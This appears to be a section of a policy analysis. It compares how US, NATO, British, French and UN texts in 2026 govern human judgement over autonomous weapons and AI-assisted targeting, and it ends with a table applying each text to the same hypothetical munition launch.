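According to Bloomberg, a new chapter on the future of targeting describes current systems as ones "in which a human initiates actions" and looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter also says that the speed of future wars and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

How much this would change depends on the action the software takes. If software sends a drone to look at the brickworks while an officer watches, the legal review and the approval are still to come. If software launches the missile, the officer has only a veto. The published extracts do not specify which kind of action is meant. A forecast of what war "may require" does not authorise anyone to use such a weapon now.

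The revision also warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war, whatever tools they use. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not supply any. It adds material on reducing civilian harm, though this may have nothing to do with Minab, since the Joint Staff says the revision took several years.

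A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Phalanx and Patriot can select and strike targets in automatic mode, so the statement is true only if the official does not count their software as AI. The official also described a stricter standard than the Pentagon's written policy requires.

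### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Department of Defense's policy is *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, last revised in January 2023. The directive's central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous.

The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the United Nations expert group, the United States said the word is deliberately flexible because the right level of human judgement differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, adds that the rule does not require manual control, because people can exercise judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. On that reading, the officer who activated the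 munition over the valley could comply without seeing the truck.

Other, more specific rules require an autonomous weapon to complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise to break off or ask an operator. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before forces receive them. They need not approve supervised weapons, such as Phalanx, that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks. The munition over the valley would need both approvals. The deputy secretary can waive the senior officials' review for urgent military need, but not the legal review.

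The directive binds the department, which can also rewrite it. Those who authorise or operate a weapon must follow the law of war, but the directive does not say when they must verify a target or judge proportionality. It also covers only weapons, and Maven applies no force itself, so the directive does not set how long an officer must spend on one of Maven's recommendations.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but by late November no new version seems to have appeared publicly. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued the update without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

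The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), thought the memorandum could signal a major change in policy. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, found no agreement on the definitions and argued for a more modest update to them.

The memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Anthropic, whose model ranked targets in Maven, had insisted that people make the final decision to use force. Contract terms like this could have required human approval where the directive does not, but the memorandum makes them much harder to keep.

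### NATO's plan to halve the delay

NATO Allied Command Transformation, the headquarters that develops the alliance's future methods, aims to cut "information-to-decision latency", the time between receiving information and deciding what to do about it, by more than half. The project, Next Generation Targeting, is also meant to reduce 10,000 potential targets to a ranked list of 1,000. NATO scheduled trials for June, September and October 2026. It gives no starting figure for latency against which to check the cut.

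Again, whether the saving leaves more time for judgement depends on the number of targets and staff. NATO promises that human judgement will remain "the ultimate authority", but it also expects the system to "shrink staff sizes" and the remaining staff to validate more targets. If half as many people validate twice as many targets, each target gets a quarter of the human time it had before.

NATO also plans to feed "legal thresholds" into the system, although none exists for proportionality and someone would have to create one. The shortlist could also prevent a commander from choosing, among similar targets, the one whose attack would least endanger civilians. If the software leaves out a launcher in an open field and keeps a similar one beside a residential block, a commander who sees only the 1,000 shortlisted targets cannot choose the one in the field.

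Next Generation Targeting is a development project and binds nobody. AJP-3.9, with its six phases and its approvals, remains the alliance's guidance.

### How Britain and France draw the line

The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on artificial intelligence requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can exercise this control by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting limits on it beforehand. The munition over the valley could therefore comply if its limits were tight enough for the place.

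In a 2021 advisory opinion, the French defence ministry's ethics committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons, by which it meant weapons that can change their own operating rules beyond a set framework and act without the military command assessing the situation. It accepted letting commanders hand over identification and engagement to weapons within limits of time and space, provided the commanders assess the situation first.

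The French ban covers weapons that can rewrite their own instructions, so it would not cover a munition with a fixed target profile, however many lorries were on the road. But a commander who relied on a week-old traffic count would hardly have assessed the situation. British policy addresses the same danger through the word "context", since a busy road is a reason to require more human involvement. The French opinion is more helpful on timing because it places at least one human assessment before activation, though it leaves open whether that assessment is enough.

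### The United Nations draft of June 2026

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. The parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a rule that all the others want. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument by the end of 2026, but left open whether it would be binding. Much of the discussion has followed what SIPRI calls a two-tier approach, which would ban weapons that forces cannot use lawfully and restrict the rest.

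The chair's draft of 5 June 2026 defined a lethal autonomous weapon as one or more weapons with integrated components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator. The definition excluded a weapon sent against a specific target that a person had already chosen, but included one for which people had chosen only a set of potential targets, or their characteristics. It therefore covers the munition over the valley but not the small missile fired at the brickworks.

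The drafters removed the word "identify" in May 2025 and restored it in December. Sari, writing for the Lieber Institute, wanted it removed again because people always do some of the identifying, if only by building the target profile, and a government could use that to claim that its weapon was not autonomous.

The June draft required human judgement and control at a level suited to the weapon and the circumstances. Views differed on how far to spell this out. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the campaign group Article 36 said at the 2025 talks that such phrases are an "overarching shorthand" that needs specific obligations to give it substance. Sari would rather leave the concept open than have negotiators adopt a shallow definition, which might mislead the states that later apply it.

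By the summer the draft contained specifics. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists a responsible chain of command, so that a human can assess whether an attack is lawful, and limits on the type of target, area, duration, scale and number of attacks. Only a human could change the weapon's targets or mission, and forces had to be able to deactivate it. The draft did not specify when the human had to make the legal assessment.

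The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) pointed out that two earlier proposals were missing. One would have banned autonomous weapons that target people, and the other would have limited autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus becomes a military objective while it carries troops, but it may be carrying schoolchildren again by the time a weapon finds it. A missile launcher's status does not change in this way, so a judgement made before the weapon is activated is more likely to remain correct.

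### What changed in September

The experts worked on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus" (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025), so every paragraph stayed open to change until the last night. According to the women's peace organisation WILPF, Belgium had warned in March against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree".

The group adopted its report overnight on 4–5 September, after Russia, the United States and some others had insisted on changes. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final text omits design and development, ethical considerations and any reference to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. In the strike on the petrol station, the munition destroyed its own sensor record. A duty to keep attacks traceable might have forced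 the army to buy a munition that transmitted its data.

The report retains something of the deleted language. When the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented it at a preparatory meeting, he said its measures to reduce risk are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

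The negotiators also changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch had asked them to attach "human" to both nouns, presumably so that nobody could argue that software may exercise the control. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Turkey, another NATO member, stated for the record that the wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control at every phase.

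Before the adoption, the chair explained how to read the definition. According to a machine-made United Nations transcript, which is not an official record, he said that it depends on what a system "is capable of doing", whatever its designers intended. He also explained the exclusion for human-chosen targets, which by then covered a "specific group of targets". This means a group determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a class of targets and the weapon selects from it, the weapon is still autonomous.

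This largely answers Sari's worry about "identify", because building a profile no longer helps a government avoid the definition. Patriot remains hard to classify because the Pentagon treats it as autonomous only in automatic mode, but it is capable of launching without approval in either mode. A battery whose operator approves every launch seems to meet the capability test but then fall outside the definition because of the exclusion.

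The adopted text is not binding, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Turkey reads even the word "must" in the text as a reference to duties that a state already has. Neither Turkey nor the United States is a party to Additional Protocol I, so Article 57 does not bind them as a treaty rule. Both have to follow customary law, but governments disagree about how closely it matches the treaty's wording.

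### Two more years of talks

By September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules. Seventy of them are among the convention's 128 parties, but decisions require consensus, so a majority is not enough. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own forms of control. Austria replied that another mandate only to discuss the subject would settle nothing.

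The review conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the experts have two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to one was "still open". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed negotiations at the General Assembly in October.

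The Austrian criticism is only partly right about this outcome, because the experts must now produce an instrument, not just elements of one. A binding protocol is still unlikely before late 2028 and would bind only the states that accepted it.

### The same launch under each text

| Text | Whom it binds | What it reserves for a person | When someone must verify the target and judge proportionality |
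|---|---|---|---|
| US joint targeting doctrine, 2026 | US forces, as internal guidance | Responsibility for attacks; no particular step in the published extracts | Not stated in the extracts |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | The Pentagon | "Appropriate" judgement over the use of force | Not settled |
| NATO's Next Generation Targeting | Nobody | "Ultimate authority" | Not settled |
| British policy, 2022 | British defence, as policy | Involvement suited to the context | Not settled; limits set beforehand may be enough |
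| French ethics committee, 2021 | Nobody, as advice | An assessment of the situation before handing tasks to the weapon | Partly settled: one assessment comes before activation |
| UN elements, September 2026 | Nobody, beyond existing law | Control and human judgement | Not settled |

None of these texts expressly requires anyone to look at the truck before the munition dives on it. The summer draft of the UN elements would have been the hardest for the officer to satisfy, because it required forces to be able to deactivate the weapon, and his munition had no radio link. He might have answered that the munition switches itself off after ninety minutes, but that would not protect a column of refugees on the main road at 15:05. The same draft banned the use of weapons whose effects the attacker cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. With 200 lorries in the box, the staff could anticipate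 that the munition would probably hit a lorry, but they had no means of limiting its effects.

The September wording also does not settle the dispute between Sari and the ICRC, because "control and human judgment" fits either view. If two allies were asked to launch the munition over the same valley, one could therefore refuse and the other agree, both citing the same sentence.
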